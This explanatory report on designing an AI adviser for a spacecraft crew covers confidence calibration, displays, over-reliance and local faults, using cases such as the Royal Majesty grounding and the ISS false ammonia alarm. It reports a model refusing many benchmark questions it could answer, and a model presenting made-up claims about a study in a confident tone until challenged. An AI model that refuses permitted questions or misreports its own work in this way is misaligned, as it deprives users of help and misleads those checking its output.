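Safeguards against misuse can make an AI adviser refuse a question even when it isn't in doubt about the answer. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, describes how Anthropic's safeguards affected tests of Claude Fable 5 in 2026. The model refused 9% of the questions on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, and still achieved the highest score recorded up to then. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, it scored 93% when an older Claude model answered the questions it refused, and 56% when the testers counted refusals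 as failures. A crew might trigger the same safeguards by asking about a toxic coolant. Passing refused questions to a second model solved most of the problem in the tests, and a ship could carry a second model for that purpose.

Even when an adviser refuses only out of doubt, it can refuse too often. At t = 0.75, withholding a diagnosis that is 95% likely to be right forfeits an expected 0.8 points, four times the gain from the 80% answer. Needless refusals may do more harm over time. Like the false alarms that Parasuraman and Riley blamed for much disuse, they take up the crew's time without helping them. An engineer who gets three in a row may stop asking, and so miss the good answers too.

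Designers can check whether a confidence threshold is too high by having the assistant record the diagnoses it withholds, then comparing them with the actual faults. If the assistant withholds diagnoses below 75% confidence and 90% of those turn out to be right, it is abstaining too much. This check works best in a simulator, where the instructors know the fault.

In some emergencies, a guess is better than silence even when it is probably wrong. Suppose smoke in a module could be coming from any of five devices, each of which takes a minute to inspect. If the crew inspects them in random order, finding the source takes three minutes on average. If the assistant names one device with a 40% chance of being right and the crew starts there, the average falls to 2.5 minutes. Any guess with more than a 20% chance of being right saves time on average.

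The guess is worth making because a mistake wastes only a minute. If the assistant's guess led the crew to vent the module's air, a mistake could kill someone, and a 40% chance of being right would be far too low. So designers should decide in advance which questions the assistant may guess at in an emergency, and allow only guesses that the crew can quickly test or reverse. The assistant should label the guess as a guess and name the next most likely device. The label may not stop a frightened crew from relying on the guess, given how readily people in Shaw and Nave's experiments adopted a chatbot's wrong answers, but with a second device on the screen, the crew will know where to check next if the first is cold.

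## How should an AI adviser signal confidence?

An AI adviser's confidence signal should match how often the adviser is right and help operators decide which answers to check. If the onboard assistant gives each of a set of diagnoses a 60% chance of being right, and 60% of them are right, the number is accurate. It still doesn't help an engineer who ignores it. An engineer who follows an inaccurate number may do worse than one who never saw it.

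### Calibration and discrimination

A system's confidence is calibrated if 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right, and the same holds at every other confidence level. To test this, a designer groups answers by stated confidence and counts how many in each group were right. The reliability table below uses the 100 hypothetical diagnoses from the abstention example. It compares three versions of the assistant that make the same diagnoses but state different levels of confidence in them.

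| Diagnoses | Right | Calibrated version | Constant version | Overconfident version |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 40 | 38 | 95% | 70% | 99% |
| 20 | 16 | 80% | 70% | 97% |
| 20 | 10 | 50% | 70% | 90% |
| 20 | 6 | 30% | 70% | 85% |
| Calibration error | | 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| Brier score | | 0.14 | 0.21 | 0.24 |
| AUC | | 0.83 | 0.50 | 0.83 |

The expected calibration error is calculated by grouping answers by stated confidence, then averaging the gap between each group's stated confidence and its share of right answers, weighted by group size. The constant version states 70% confidence for all 100 diagnoses, which puts them in one group. Its error is zero because 70% of them are right.

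The Brier score is the average of (p − y)², where p is the stated probability and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A diagnosis given with 90% confidence adds 0.01 if it is right and 0.81 if it is wrong, so lower scores are better. If the true chance of being right is q, the expected score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q),

which is lowest when p = q. A system therefore gains nothing by exaggerating or understating its confidence.

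The area under the curve (AUC) measures discrimination. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

The constant version has no calibration error, but it gives good and bad diagnoses the same number, so it can't help the crew choose which ones to check. The overconfident version's numbers are badly wrong, but they rank the diagnoses in the same order as the calibrated version's. A designer with good records of past diagnoses could correct those numbers by displaying 30% whenever the model reports 85%. Relabelling can't repair the constant version, because every diagnosis would still get the same number.

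### Where a language model's confidence comes from

A language model writes text in small pieces called tokens and computes a probability for each possible next token. For a multiple-choice question, software can read the probabilities of the letters A to D and use the highest as the model's confidence. Short written answers need another step. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, showed a model its own answer, asked whether it was true or false, and used the probability of "true" as its confidence.

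Many commercial models don't reveal their token probabilities. The probabilities are also hard to interpret when a model reasons in writing before it answers. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* that a model that has just written "the answer should be C" will give C a very high probability, however weak the reasoning was.

Another method is to ask the model the same question several times and measure how often its answers agree. If it attributes the fault to the flow sensor in eight of ten answers, the confidence is 80%. Asking ten times takes ten times the computing power, which may be scarce on a ship. The method also gives a score of 100% to a model that makes the same mistake every time.

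The simplest method is to ask the model to state its confidence as a number. This works with any model, but the wording of the request can affect the answer. Models also tend to give round numbers, as people do. Michael and colleagues found that 91.4% of the confidence figures from ordinary chat models on one test were multiples of 5%, compared with 61.1% of those from reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering.

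Researchers disagree about which method is best. Steyvers and colleagues cite work in which token probabilities were more accurate than stated confidence, while Michael and colleagues found stated confidence slightly better calibrated for GPT-4o and two Llama models. A designer would have to compare the methods on the ship's own equipment and faults.

### How well calibrated are recent models?

Recent models' confidence is informative but often too high, especially on hard questions. Michael and colleagues tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025 on six sets of questions. The models' stated confidence averaged 88%, and their accuracy averaged 79%. They were overconfident on the hard sets and underconfident on the easy ones, a pattern psychologists had already found in people.

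In one set, models had to predict a person's age at death from their sex and current age, and state the chance that the prediction would be correct to within a given number of years. The researchers calculated the true chance from US life tables. For a one-year margin, the models' average confidence was 34.2%, while the true chance was 9.6%. For a 20-year margin, average confidence was 80.5% and the true chance was 92.0%. The reasoning models did much better, with average confidence across the whole set within one percentage point of the true figure.

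ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, gave 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions, including some that nobody could answer without having been in a particular place. Guessing among four options with 25% confidence scores 0.1875 on the Brier measure. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.103, about the same as a human volunteer with internet access, but five models did worse than guessing. The Brier score also rewards accuracy, so it doesn't measure calibration alone. Gemini 3.1 Pro was right 82.7% of the time, and stating 82.7% for every answer would have scored 0.143. Its lower score means that its confidence did help to separate right answers from wrong ones.

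A ship's assistant has to find facts in documents. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, Sánchez (2026) tested six models on this kind of task, having them answer financial questions by searching a folder that also contained irrelevant files. GPT-5.6 Sol gave nearly all its answers with confidence of 90 or more out of 100. Those answers averaged 98 in confidence, and 81% were right. Claude Fable 5 used more of the scale, and its answers in the same range averaged 94 in confidence and were right 89% of the time. The automatic grader rejected some correct answers because of their format, so the true gaps between confidence and accuracy are probably smaller.

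Models are worst at predicting whether they can solve unsolved problems. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra list open conjectures in geometry that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of resolving, then attempt them. After they removed unsuitable problems, 87 remained.

| Stated chance of success | Problems | Average stated chance | Solved |
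| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50–59% | 42 | 52.5% | 4.8% |
| 60–69% | 19 | 62.1% | 5.3% |
| 70–79% | 17 | 72.4% | 17.6% |
| 80–89% | 8 | 82.5% | 37.5% |
| 90–99% | 1 | 90.0% | 0% |

The model's probabilities implied that it would solve about 54 problems, but it solved 9. Its Brier score was 0.351, whereas a forecaster who gave every problem a 10% chance would have scored about 0.09. But its AUC was 0.71, so anyone with time for only a few problems would have benefited from starting with those it rated highest. Selecting problems that the model rated above 50% probably exaggerated its overconfidence, because such a list will contain many that it overrated.

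*Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) found that when models judged whether a text was faithful to its source, newer models' verdicts were more consistent with their stated confidence than older models' were. A model can be consistent in this way and still misjudge how often it is right.

### Fixed reliability against updated confidence

The best-known evidence that operators can use a confidence signal comes from aviation. McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, had 30 instructor pilots each fly 28 approaches in a moving simulator. An aid based on a neural network helped them detect ice on the aircraft and respond to it. Half of the pilots knew only the aid's overall reliability, while the other half saw a continually updated display of the aid's confidence in its own performance.

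Pilots with the updated display had significantly fewer stalls caused by icing. They were also more likely to reverse their first response when it wasn't working, and they estimated the aid's accuracy more precisely. Both groups had information about the aid's reliability, so the benefit can't have come just from learning that it was fallible. An overall figure gives the pilot no reason to trust one piece of advice more than another. In Lee and See's terms, the updates allowed greater temporal specificity.

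This result is more encouraging than the average in Vaccaro and colleagues' analysis, where showing an AI's confidence made no significant difference. The pilots may have benefited from practising repeatedly and soon seeing from the aircraft's behaviour whether a response had worked. Most experiments in that analysis had no practice or feedback.

### Graded alarms

An alarm can also signal confidence by having more than two states, a design called a likelihood alarm. Suppose the pump alarm, which is real 190 times out of 680, has two levels, warning and caution. It gives 160 warnings, of which 140 are real, and 520 cautions, of which 50 are real. If the crew has time to check only 160 alarms, checking the warnings will find 140 faults. With a single level, checking 160 alarms at random would find about 45. The danger is that the crew learns to ignore cautions and so misses the other 50 faults.

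According to Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk, in *Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems*, research suggests that the extra information in three-stage alarms can guide operators' behaviour and make their decisions more accurate. Zirk, Wiczorek and Manzey (2020), in *Do We Really Need More Stages?*, compared three-stage and four-stage alarms with two ordinary alarms that differed in how readily they sounded. They attribute the earlier success of three-stage alarms to people responding differently to each stage. They also say a fourth stage might add nothing, because people might simplify by treating two of the stages alike.

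The number of stages should therefore probably match the number of responses an operator can make. Yang's rule for alarms has three responses: ignore, check and comply. A fourth stage would be useful only if it called for a fourth response, such as waking the rest of the crew.

### What people infer from the wording of an answer

When an assistant gives no explicit signal, people judge its confidence from how it writes. In Steyvers and colleagues' first experiment, 122 people read answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or GPT-4o, each with an explanation, and estimated the chance that each answer was right. The models' token probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUC of about 0.75 to 0.78, while the people's estimates reached only 0.59 to 0.60, close to guessing. On the multiple-choice questions, people generally overestimated the models' accuracy.

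In a second experiment with 179 people, the researchers prompted the models to begin their explanations with phrases such as "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". People's estimates rose with each step up in expressed certainty. Longer explanations also raised their estimates but didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. The AUC was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for answers with only the statement of certainty.

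The wording in this experiment didn't depend on the model's actual confidence. To estimate the effect of wording that did, the researchers kept only the judgments in which the wording happened to match the model's confidence. In those cases, people's estimates were better calibrated and discriminated better. No participant used a system whose wording always matched its confidence, so the experiment can't show whether people would learn to rely on the wording. It does suggest that a designer should have software choose the phrase from a tested estimate of confidence, and keep explanations about equally long whether confidence is high or low.

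Telling people about a system's weaknesses in advance seems to have less effect. Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, showed 418 people in the UK an AI's assessments of 15 skin lesions. Some had received little information about the system, and others had seen examples of its predictions. One group had also learned that rotating, blurring or brightening an image slightly could change the result. Compared with giving people little information, this disclosure had an inconsistent effect on their ratings of individual cases and no reliable effect on their trust in the system as a whole. It made no difference whether the examples showed confident or unconfident predictions.

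Which 15 cases people saw explained about 31% of the variation in how closely their case-by-case trust matched the AI's performance, while the introductory information added only about 3%. Part of that difference arises because the AI performed better on some sets of cases than on others, so the match would have varied even if everyone's trust had been the same. The cases and the information explained similar shares of the variation in the trust ratings themselves, about 6% and 5%. The researchers found no evidence that calibration improved with experience, but participants didn't see the correct diagnoses and so had little to learn from. A crew that trains on known faults would be better able to learn.

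### Numbers, words, colours or ranked alternatives?

None of these experiments compared all the common formats, so the choice depends largely on what the operator has to decide.

| Format | Strength | Weakness | Best use |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Number ("70%") | The operator can compare it with a break-even reliability | Can look more precise than the record behind it | Decisions with known costs and time to think |
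| Words ("I am not sure") | Easy to read within an answer | Imprecise | Conversation, together with a number |
| Colour band | Quick to read | Hides differences within a band | Urgent decisions with two or three possible responses |
| Ranked alternatives | Shows what else the fault might be | Slower to read, and the real cause may be missing | Diagnosis |

Colour bands work best if each colour corresponds to an action. With the costs used for the pump, the crew should act on a diagnosis without checking it only when confidence is above 98%, so a diagnosis at 95% should appear in the "check" colour. For changing an air filter, 95% might be enough to act without checking. If the colours depended only on confidence, both diagnoses would have the same colour, and the crew would have to remember which action it meant for each job.

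A ranked list of possible causes gives operators information that a single probability can't. Suppose the assistant gives pump failure a 55% chance. If a broken flow sensor accounts for another 40%, measuring the motor current will probably settle the question, but one measurement may not help much if the remaining 45% is spread over ten unlikely causes. The list should include "another cause", or the crew may assume that one of the listed causes must be right.

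For the pump alarm, the assistant could display "Flow sensor fault 70%, pump failure 25%, another cause 5%" in the "check" colour, with an instruction to read the motor current. It could add that 28 of the last 40 diagnoses with this level of confidence were right, so the crew would know how much evidence was behind the 70%.

### Why explanations can raise agreement without improving judgment

An explanation helps operators tell right answers from wrong ones only if it makes the right ones more convincing. Language models can argue fluently for either. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* reports an experiment in which adding an explanation without links increased agreement with both right and wrong answers.

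Suppose explanations lead the crew to accept ten more diagnoses in every hundred without checking, and seven of the ten are right. If a check counts as a loss of 2 and acting on a wrong diagnosis as a loss of 100, the crew saves 14 on the seven right diagnoses and loses 294 on the three wrong ones, after subtracting the checks it skipped. A survey would probably still find that the crew liked the explanations and trusted the assistant more.

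A NASA experiment shows how displaying more information can reduce checking. *Effects of Transparency on Pilot Trust and Agreement*, by Sadler, Battiste and colleagues, describes tests of a planner that recommends where to land when an aircraft can't reach its destination. Twelve airline pilots, working on the ground under time pressure, each completed six scenarios, diverting six aircraft in every one. In some scenarios they saw only the recommended airport and basic facts about it. In others they also saw the probability of landing there on the first attempt, either with or without the reasons for it.

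Pilots trusted the system least when it gave only a recommendation and most when it also gave its reasons. They looked up the weather reports or approach charts behind more than 60% of the recommendations given alone, but only 28% to 44% of those that came with a probability. Adding the reasons changed checking little, so the probability seems to have had more effect than the reasons. The paper's abstract reports that agreement rose with transparency, but the effect was not statistically significant. Pilots accepted most recommendations in every condition.

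The pilots may have been sensible to check less, since they were busy and the planner always recommended the best option its calculations could find. Because the planner always did this, the experiment couldn't test whether transparency helped pilots recognise bad advice.

The study did show that pilots interpreted the probability with some care. When the chance of a successful landing was high, they explored other options for 37% to 38% of aircraft, compared with 74% when they saw no probability. When the chance was low, they explored other options for 76% to 78%, even though the planner had found nothing better. A pilot who sees a 55% chance of landing successfully at one airport still doesn't know whether another airport would be safer. An adviser that displays a probability should therefore make clear whether it is the chance that the action will succeed or the chance that the recommendation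 is the best one.

Explanations are more useful when they give operators something to check. An engineer can verify "The motor current is 4.1 amperes, and the procedure treats 3 or more as a sensor fault" in a few seconds because it cites a reading and a rule. "The flow pattern is consistent with sensor degradation" sounds expert but gives the engineer little to check.

### When the system is confidently wrong

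A confidence signal can't show which of a system's most confident answers are wrong. Even the calibrated version of the assistant is wrong on 2 of the 40 diagnoses it gives with 95% confidence, and those two look the same as the other 38. Real models can make many such errors. In Sánchez's test with the full folder of documents, 72% of the wrong answers that came with a number had a stated confidence of 80 or more. After Sánchez provisionally corrected the grading, the share was still about half.

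Bad data can also cause confident errors. If the flow sensor is broken and the assistant has no other reading, its token probabilities may strongly favour pump failure, ten samples may all agree, and its stated confidence may be 95%. All three methods estimate how well the diagnosis fits the model's input without testing whether that input is true.

A separate signal can sometimes warn that a case is unfamiliar. The skin-lesion system in Ventura and colleagues' study showed a reliability score based on how well each image fitted the model's training data. One image had a melanoma score of 98 out of 100 but a reliability score of 11. A ship's assistant could display a similar warning for a fault unlike any in its records, but this would not help with a broken sensor that produced a normal-looking reading.

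If a system's high confidence leads people to check less, they are least likely to catch its high-confidence errors. An action that is hard to undo should therefore require an independent check, however confident the system is. In the first step of the low-flow procedure, for example, the engineer checks the motor current before anyone touches the pump.

Sánchez argues that each claim also needs its own evidence that others can verify, because one answer can mix sound and unsound claims. While Sánchez was preparing the paper with Claude Fable 5, the model presented accurate tables of results and three false claims about the study in the same confident tone. Sánchez detected the problem by challenging inconsistencies in the model's account of the study's design, then checked the source documents. The model responded that it had made the claims up.

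## How can a crew detect a fault in one part of a system?

A crew can detect a fault in one part of a system by comparing that part's output with evidence that the fault can't affect. A confidence signal isn't enough, because a system can report high confidence in a conclusion drawn from a broken sensor. Local faults, which affect a single sensor, function, document or subject, are hard to notice because everything else keeps working, which builds the crew's trust in the system.

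Suppose the onboard assistant has ten functions that the crew uses equally often, each right 98% of the time. If one function drops to 50%, the assistant as a whole is still right 93% of the time. In a week of 50 answers, the crew would get three or four wrong answers instead of one. They would notice the difference only if they found out which answers were wrong.

The faulty part may also keep producing plausible output. Someone would investigate if pump B's flow sensor suddenly read zero, but might not if it froze at 97%, because every reading would look like last week's. Software could still detect that the number had stopped varying. A fault is hardest to detect when the system replaces a missing measurement with an estimate, because the estimate keeps changing in a believable way.

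### The grounding of the *Royal Majesty*

An estimate of this kind led the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* onto a shoal near Nantucket on 10 June 1995. None of the 1,509 people aboard were hurt. The US National Transportation Safety Board's accident report, *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997), puts the damage and lost revenue at about $7 million.

The ship had left Bermuda for Boston at midday on 9 June. About 52 minutes later, the cable to its GPS antenna came loose. The GPS receiver switched to dead reckoning, estimating the ship's position from its last known position and its heading and speed. The autopilot treated these estimates as satellite positions and so stopped correcting for wind and current. The ship drifted sideways at about half a nautical mile an hour and was 17 miles off course when it ran aground. Until then, the map on the bridge showed it on its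 planned route.

The receiver signaled the change only weakly. It chirped for one second and displayed "SOL" and "DR" in very small letters, in a chart room behind the officers' console. The officers knew what the letters meant and read positions off the same receiver every hour, yet none of them noticed. The receiver also marked its data as invalid, but the autopilot's designers hadn't programmed it to read that mark because they expected a receiver without satellite data to send blank fields. The installer could have connected a louder external alarm but hadn't.

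The crew had several other ways to discover the error.

| Check | Independent of the fault? | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Position alarm | No | It compared the receiver's position with the autopilot's own estimate, and both now came from the same compass and speed log |
| Hourly positions on a paper chart | No | The officers copied them from the same receiver |
| Loran-C, a radio navigation system | Yes | Nobody compared it deliberately with the GPS |
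| Depth alarm | Yes | Someone had left it at 0 metres, the setting for harbours, instead of 3 |
| Buoys | Yes | The chief officer misidentified one, and the second officer never saw the next |
| Lookouts | Yes | They reported unexpected lights and discoloured water, but the second officer took no action |

Plotting positions more carefully would not have helped, because the chart and the electronic map used the same source. The position alarm was misleading because it had worked before. Earlier losses of signal had made the GPS position jump and set off the alarm, so the officers had some reason to think the GPS was working when the alarm stayed silent. The NTSB calls this a primary/backup inversion, in which operators rely on a backup warning instead of the main indicator.

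The independent checks failed because people didn't use them properly. The chief officer expected to pass a buoy at the entrance to the shipping lanes, and a radar target appeared at about the right time and place. The target was probably a different buoy, about 17 miles west of the lanes, but the officer couldn't confirm it by eye because of glare from the setting sun. The second officer later told the captain that the next buoy had come into view, although it had not.

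An automatic comparison of the GPS and Loran-C positions would have depended less on the officers' judgment. The officers expected the two to agree to within a mile near Bermuda. If the ship drifted steadily, an alarm set for a two-mile difference would have sounded after about four hours, more than a day before the grounding. The NTSB concludes that such an alarm might have prevented the accident.

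### The ammonia leak that did not exist

On the International Space Station, a local fault set off a loud alarm instead of causing a silent error. The station uses water to carry heat away from equipment inside, and toxic ammonia to carry it to the radiators outside. The two exchange heat without mixing. The ammonia is at higher pressure, so a break in a heat exchanger could let it into the water loop. ESA's *L-142*, an entry in an astronaut's training log, explains how the crew or the ground might notice a small leak. Nobody is adding water, so if an accurate reading shows that the amount of fluid in the loop's accumulator has risen, the extra must be ammonia.

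According to Harding (2015), in *ISS returning to normal following false ammonia leak alert*, the quantity reading wrongly jumped by 15 percentage points on 14 January 2015 and set off a toxic-atmosphere warning. Two seconds later, three cards in the computer that relayed the reading failed a self-test, and flight controllers could no longer see the quantity. NASA's *New Book Offers Inside Look at Station Flight Controllers* describes how software stopped the fans and closed the vents between modules while the crew moved to the Russian segment, which has no ammonia systems, and closed the hatch.

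Controllers briefly let the crew back into the US segment, but the crew had to leave again when cabin pressure there rose, which seemed to confirm a leak. The response to the alarm had caused the rise, mainly because the ventilation was off. The only installed monitor that could have measured ammonia in that segment was unplugged, and the crew couldn't reach it from behind the hatch. When controllers turned the relay computer off and on again, the accumulator reading returned to normal. Nine or ten hours after the alarm, astronauts wearing masks tested the air and found no ammonia.

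Leaving the US segment was still the right response, because a real leak could have killed the crew and they lost a day's work to a false alarm. But a crew on the way to Mars would have to work out the cause without specialists on the line, so they would need to know which evidence was independent of the alarm. The station's pressure reading was not independent. It matched the alarm because people and software had acted on the alarm. Similarly, two position estimates on the *Royal Majesty* agreed because they shared their inputs.

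### How far should distrust spread?

When a crew finds a fault in one function, they have to decide how much to doubt the others. Let s be the probability that the fault's cause also affects a second function, and b the usual probability that the second function is faulty. The probability that it is faulty now is

s + (1 − s)b.

If b is 2% and the two functions have almost nothing in common, so that s is 1%, the result is 3%. If s is 50% instead, the result is 51%. A worn bearing in pump B should barely affect the crew's trust in the carbon dioxide monitor, but a failed data unit should make them doubt every reading that passes through it.

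Researchers disagree about whether people make this distinction. They call trust component-specific when people judge each part separately, and system-wide when a fault in one part changes people's trust in the others. Muir and Moray, in *Trust in automation. Part II. Experimental studies of trust and human intervention*, found that distrust in one function of an automatic component spread to another function of the same component, but not to independent components. Under the formula, distrust should spread in roughly this way. The failed 2021 replication doesn't settle the matter, because the mismatch it reported was about what trust is based on. Muir and Moray had found that trust rests at first on faith and only later on dependability, whereas in the replication it rested on dependability throughout.

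Experiments with aircraft gauges suggest that distrust of one faulty aid spreads to reliable ones. Keller and Rice gave people one perfect aid and one unreliable one, and people tended to treat the two as a unit. In *Applying the Compliance-Reliance Model to System-Wide Trust Theory in an Aviation Task* (Tunstall, Geels-Blair and Rice, 2013), people monitored eight gauges, each with its own aid. One aid was 70% reliable and the other seven never made a mistake. People depended less on the seven perfect aids whether the faulty one gave false alarms or missed faults. False alarms had the larger effect, reducing both compliance with the perfect aids' alarms and reliance on their silence.

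Stopping distrust of one component from spreading to the others has proved hard. Lopez, Watkins and Pak (2022) review two attempts in *Enhancing component-specific trust with consumer automated systems through humanness design*. Walliser and colleagues gave people feedback on each component's performance, which helped them tell the components apart, but one bad component still lowered trust in the good ones. Kluck and colleagues gave four drones different colours, sizes and wing shapes, but distrust still spread.

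Capiola, Hamdan and colleagues (2024) found in *The Effect of Asset Degradation on Trust in Swarms* that people were less willing to rely on a whole swarm of robots when some of its members were degraded, even after the researchers controlled for how well the swarm performed. Some of that caution may be reasonable, since each robot coordinates with its neighbours.

Fighter pilots seem better at limiting their distrust to the faulty part. Dolan (2024), in *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms sheds light on the dynamics*, describes an experiment by Lyons and colleagues in which 13 experienced pilots each flew six simulated missions with four drones. In four of the missions, one drone made errors. The pilots' trust in the other drones did not fall significantly, whether or not the drones had different names and capabilities. With so few pilots, the experiment could easily have missed a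 moderate drop.

### Would separate voices help?

Lopez and colleagues tested whether people would distinguish the parts of a system more easily if each had its own voice. They had 82 students use a simulated phone app to set the lights in four rooms, by hand or through voice assistants. Half the students had one assistant for the whole house, and the others had a different one for each room. All the lights worked perfectly for 12 trials. Then the living-room controls fell to 60% reliability for 48 trials while the rest stayed perfect. The students rated their trust from 0 to 100 after each stage.

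| Average trust | One voice, before | One voice, after | Four voices, before | Four voices, after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Living room | 47 | 21 | 45 | 24 |
| Other three rooms | 46 | 65 | 45 | 42 |

Lopez and colleagues conclude that four voices encouraged component-specific trust, because with four voices only trust in the living room changed significantly. With one voice, trust also changed in the other rooms, where it rose. Those rooms had never failed, so the rise brought trust closer to the automation's actual reliability. Students with one voice ended up trusting the rooms that worked 44 points more than the faulty one, compared with 18 points for students with four voices. The number of voices also did not significantly affect how often students used the automation in each room. These results give designers little reason to divide a ship's assistant into several characters.

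### What reconciles the experiments?

Lopez and colleagues suggest that people may judge a system as a whole when they are busy or have little choice about using it. Many of the experiments in which distrust spread had time limits or a second task. But workload can't be the full explanation. A follow-up to Keller and Rice's experiment removed the second task and gave people more information and feedback, and distrust still spread under almost all conditions. The fighter pilots had plenty to do, yet they judged each drone separately.

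Experience with the system fits the results better. Only three of the studies that Lopez and colleagues discuss took place over several days, and all three found evidence of component-specific trust. In most of the others, students used an unfamiliar system for less than an hour. No one had directly tested whether people learn to distinguish between components as they use a system for longer.

People's beliefs about shared causes may also matter. The controllers in a simulated plant do visibly different jobs, while eight identical aids on eight gauges could easily run the same software, so a student who distrusts all eight after one fails may be making a reasonable guess. This could also explain why new colours and names don't help, since they don't show what the components have in common. A crew that uses an assistant for months will probably learn to judge its functions separately, but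 a designer can reduce the guesswork by displaying which functions depend on the same sensor or data unit.

### Designing for local faults

Designers should give the crew an independent cue for every function that a serious decision depends on. To find one, they can trace each reading back through its software, data unit, power supply and sensor, and look for a second reading that takes a different path. For pump B, the motor current is a good check on the flow sensor. But if both readings pass through one data unit, the engineer should measure the current at the pump's power panel instead of reading it on the screen. Designers should also ask whether the response to an alarm could change the second reading, as happened with the station's cabin pressure.

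Each function also needs its own status indicator where the crew already looks. A single status light for the whole assistant would have stayed green on the *Royal Majesty*. The NTSB recommended that critical alarms sound continuously until someone silences them, and that navigation systems compare independent receivers and alert the crew when they disagree. Capiola and colleagues advise designers to show a swarm's health and performance so that people don't abandon a working system or trust a failing one too much.

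Every value should be displayed with its source and age. On the *Royal Majesty*, "Position estimated from speed and heading, last satellite fix 12:52 yesterday" would have been hard to misread. Each device must also pass this label to the next, since the ship's "invalid" mark was lost between devices. Engineers can look for such gaps with a failure modes and effects analysis, in which they consider how each component could fail and how the rest of the system would respond. The NTSB concluded that this analysis would probably have revealed the ship's weaknesses, and recommended repeating it when equipment changes.

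Finally, a display should distinguish a measurement that detected nothing from one that failed or was never taken. All three cases occurred during the ammonia alarm.

| Display | Example from the space station | What the crew can conclude |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Not measured | The ammonia monitor was unplugged | Nothing, until someone takes a measurement |
| Measurement failed | The relay computer lost the accumulator reading | Nothing about ammonia, but the computer's earlier readings are suspect |
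| Measured, nothing found | The astronauts' air tests detected no ammonia | A leak is less likely, at least at that place and time |

Suppose a crew thinks a leak is 50% likely, and their monitor detects nine in ten leaks and never gives a false alarm. If the monitor finds nothing, the probability of a leak falls to about 9%, but if the monitor is unplugged, the probability stays at 50%. If the screen shows a blank space in both cases, the crew can't tell which one they are in.

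### NASA's triage prototype

*Toward Evidence-Driven Human-Agent-Robot Teaming for Earth-Independent Anomaly Triage* (Lopez-Francos, Shalal and Gallagher, 2026) adapts the ammonia alarm to a ship bound for Mars and describes a prototype that follows several of these rules. The prototype, developed partly at NASA's Ames Research Center, uses a language model to talk to the crew and propose ways of gathering evidence. The model can't alter the official record of the incident or determine how likely each explanation is. Separate software does both, and stores the source, time, location and quality of every piece of evidence.

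The demonstration had five steps:

1. Artificial sensor data triggered an alarm. The diagnostic software ranked three explanations: a real ammonia leak, a faulty instrument, and a harmless change in the cooling system.
2. A small talking robot alerted the crew, confirmed that they were isolated, and asked whether they had noticed irritation, haze, droplets or odd behaviour in the equipment. The system stored their original words along with its interpretation. It kept the leak on the list, because the crew's observations alone couldn't rule it out.
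3. The software identified a measurement near the heat exchanger as the next useful evidence. It rejected sending a person and gave a wheeled robot a task with a fixed target and stopping conditions.
4. The robot drove to a mock heat exchanger, took a photograph and returned a simulated ammonia reading of zero. The software recorded this as a negative measurement, distinct from missing data or a failed attempt.
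5. A faulty instrument became the leading explanation, but the crew stayed isolated. After they approved it, ordinary software reset a mock data unit and the alarm data cleared. A separate input then reported no ammonia, and the crew kept the final decision about recovery.

Clearing the alarm data with a reset supports the theory that the instrument was faulty, but only a measurement of the air can show that the air is safe. Lopez-Francos and colleagues note that a negative reading at one location doesn't show that the whole cabin is safe.

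The demonstration shows that the components can work together, but Lopez-Francos and colleagues leave the system's effects on crews' diagnostic accuracy, workload and trust to future studies. They have yet to test it with missing, delayed or conflicting evidence, which a crew should expect when an instrument is broken. The robot's reading helps only if it doesn't pass through the suspect data unit.

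### A language model that is wrong about one subject

A fault in a language model can be confined to one subject. Suppose the assistant covers 20 subjects and answers 99% of questions correctly in 19 of them, but only 40% on the water recycler. Its overall accuracy is still 96%. If designers test it with 50 questions drawn at random from all 20 subjects, there is about a one in five chance that they will see no wrong answers about the recycler. They should therefore test each subject separately and show the crew the accuracy for each one, along with the number of questions tested.

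The crew also needs independent evidence about the subject itself. If the ship's library holds an outdated recycler manual, the assistant may copy the wrong bolt torque from it accurately and with high confidence. Asking again will produce the same answer, and a second model that searches the same library may repeat it. A label on the housing or a message to Earth would be a better check.

The assistant's searches need the same three displays as a sensor. "No earlier faults found" could mean that the assistant searched the maintenance log and found none, that the log was unavailable, or that the assistant never searched. Ordinary software, rather than the language model, should record and display which of these happened, because the model can write the same reassuring sentence in all three cases.

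When the crew finds an error, its cause should determine which other answers they distrust. If the recycler manual is out of date, they should doubt every answer based on it and check any other manuals that came in the same update. If the model answered from general training, they should be wary of its answers about other specialised equipment that its training text may rarely have covered. A fault may also affect several subjects. A model that confuses two units of pressure, for example, could give bad advice about coolant, cabin air and oxygen tanks, so the crew should log the kind of mistake as well as the subject.

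## Which measures reduce over-reliance?

Independent evidence helps only if the crew looks at it, and a crew that has used a dependable assistant for months may have stopped looking. To counter this, designers can make operators think before seeing the advice, train them on the aid's failures, change who does which task, or have the system react when an operator seems to trust it too much. The first two measures have the most direct evidence. However, making people think first also leads them to reject some good advice, and failure training seems to help only with the kind of failure they have practised.

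| Measure | How it should work | Main cost | Effect on under-reliance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Thinking before seeing the advice | The operator has a judgment to compare with the advice | Effort on every question | Tends to increase it |
| Training on failures | The operator learns that the aid fails, and how | Simulator time | Largely unmeasured |
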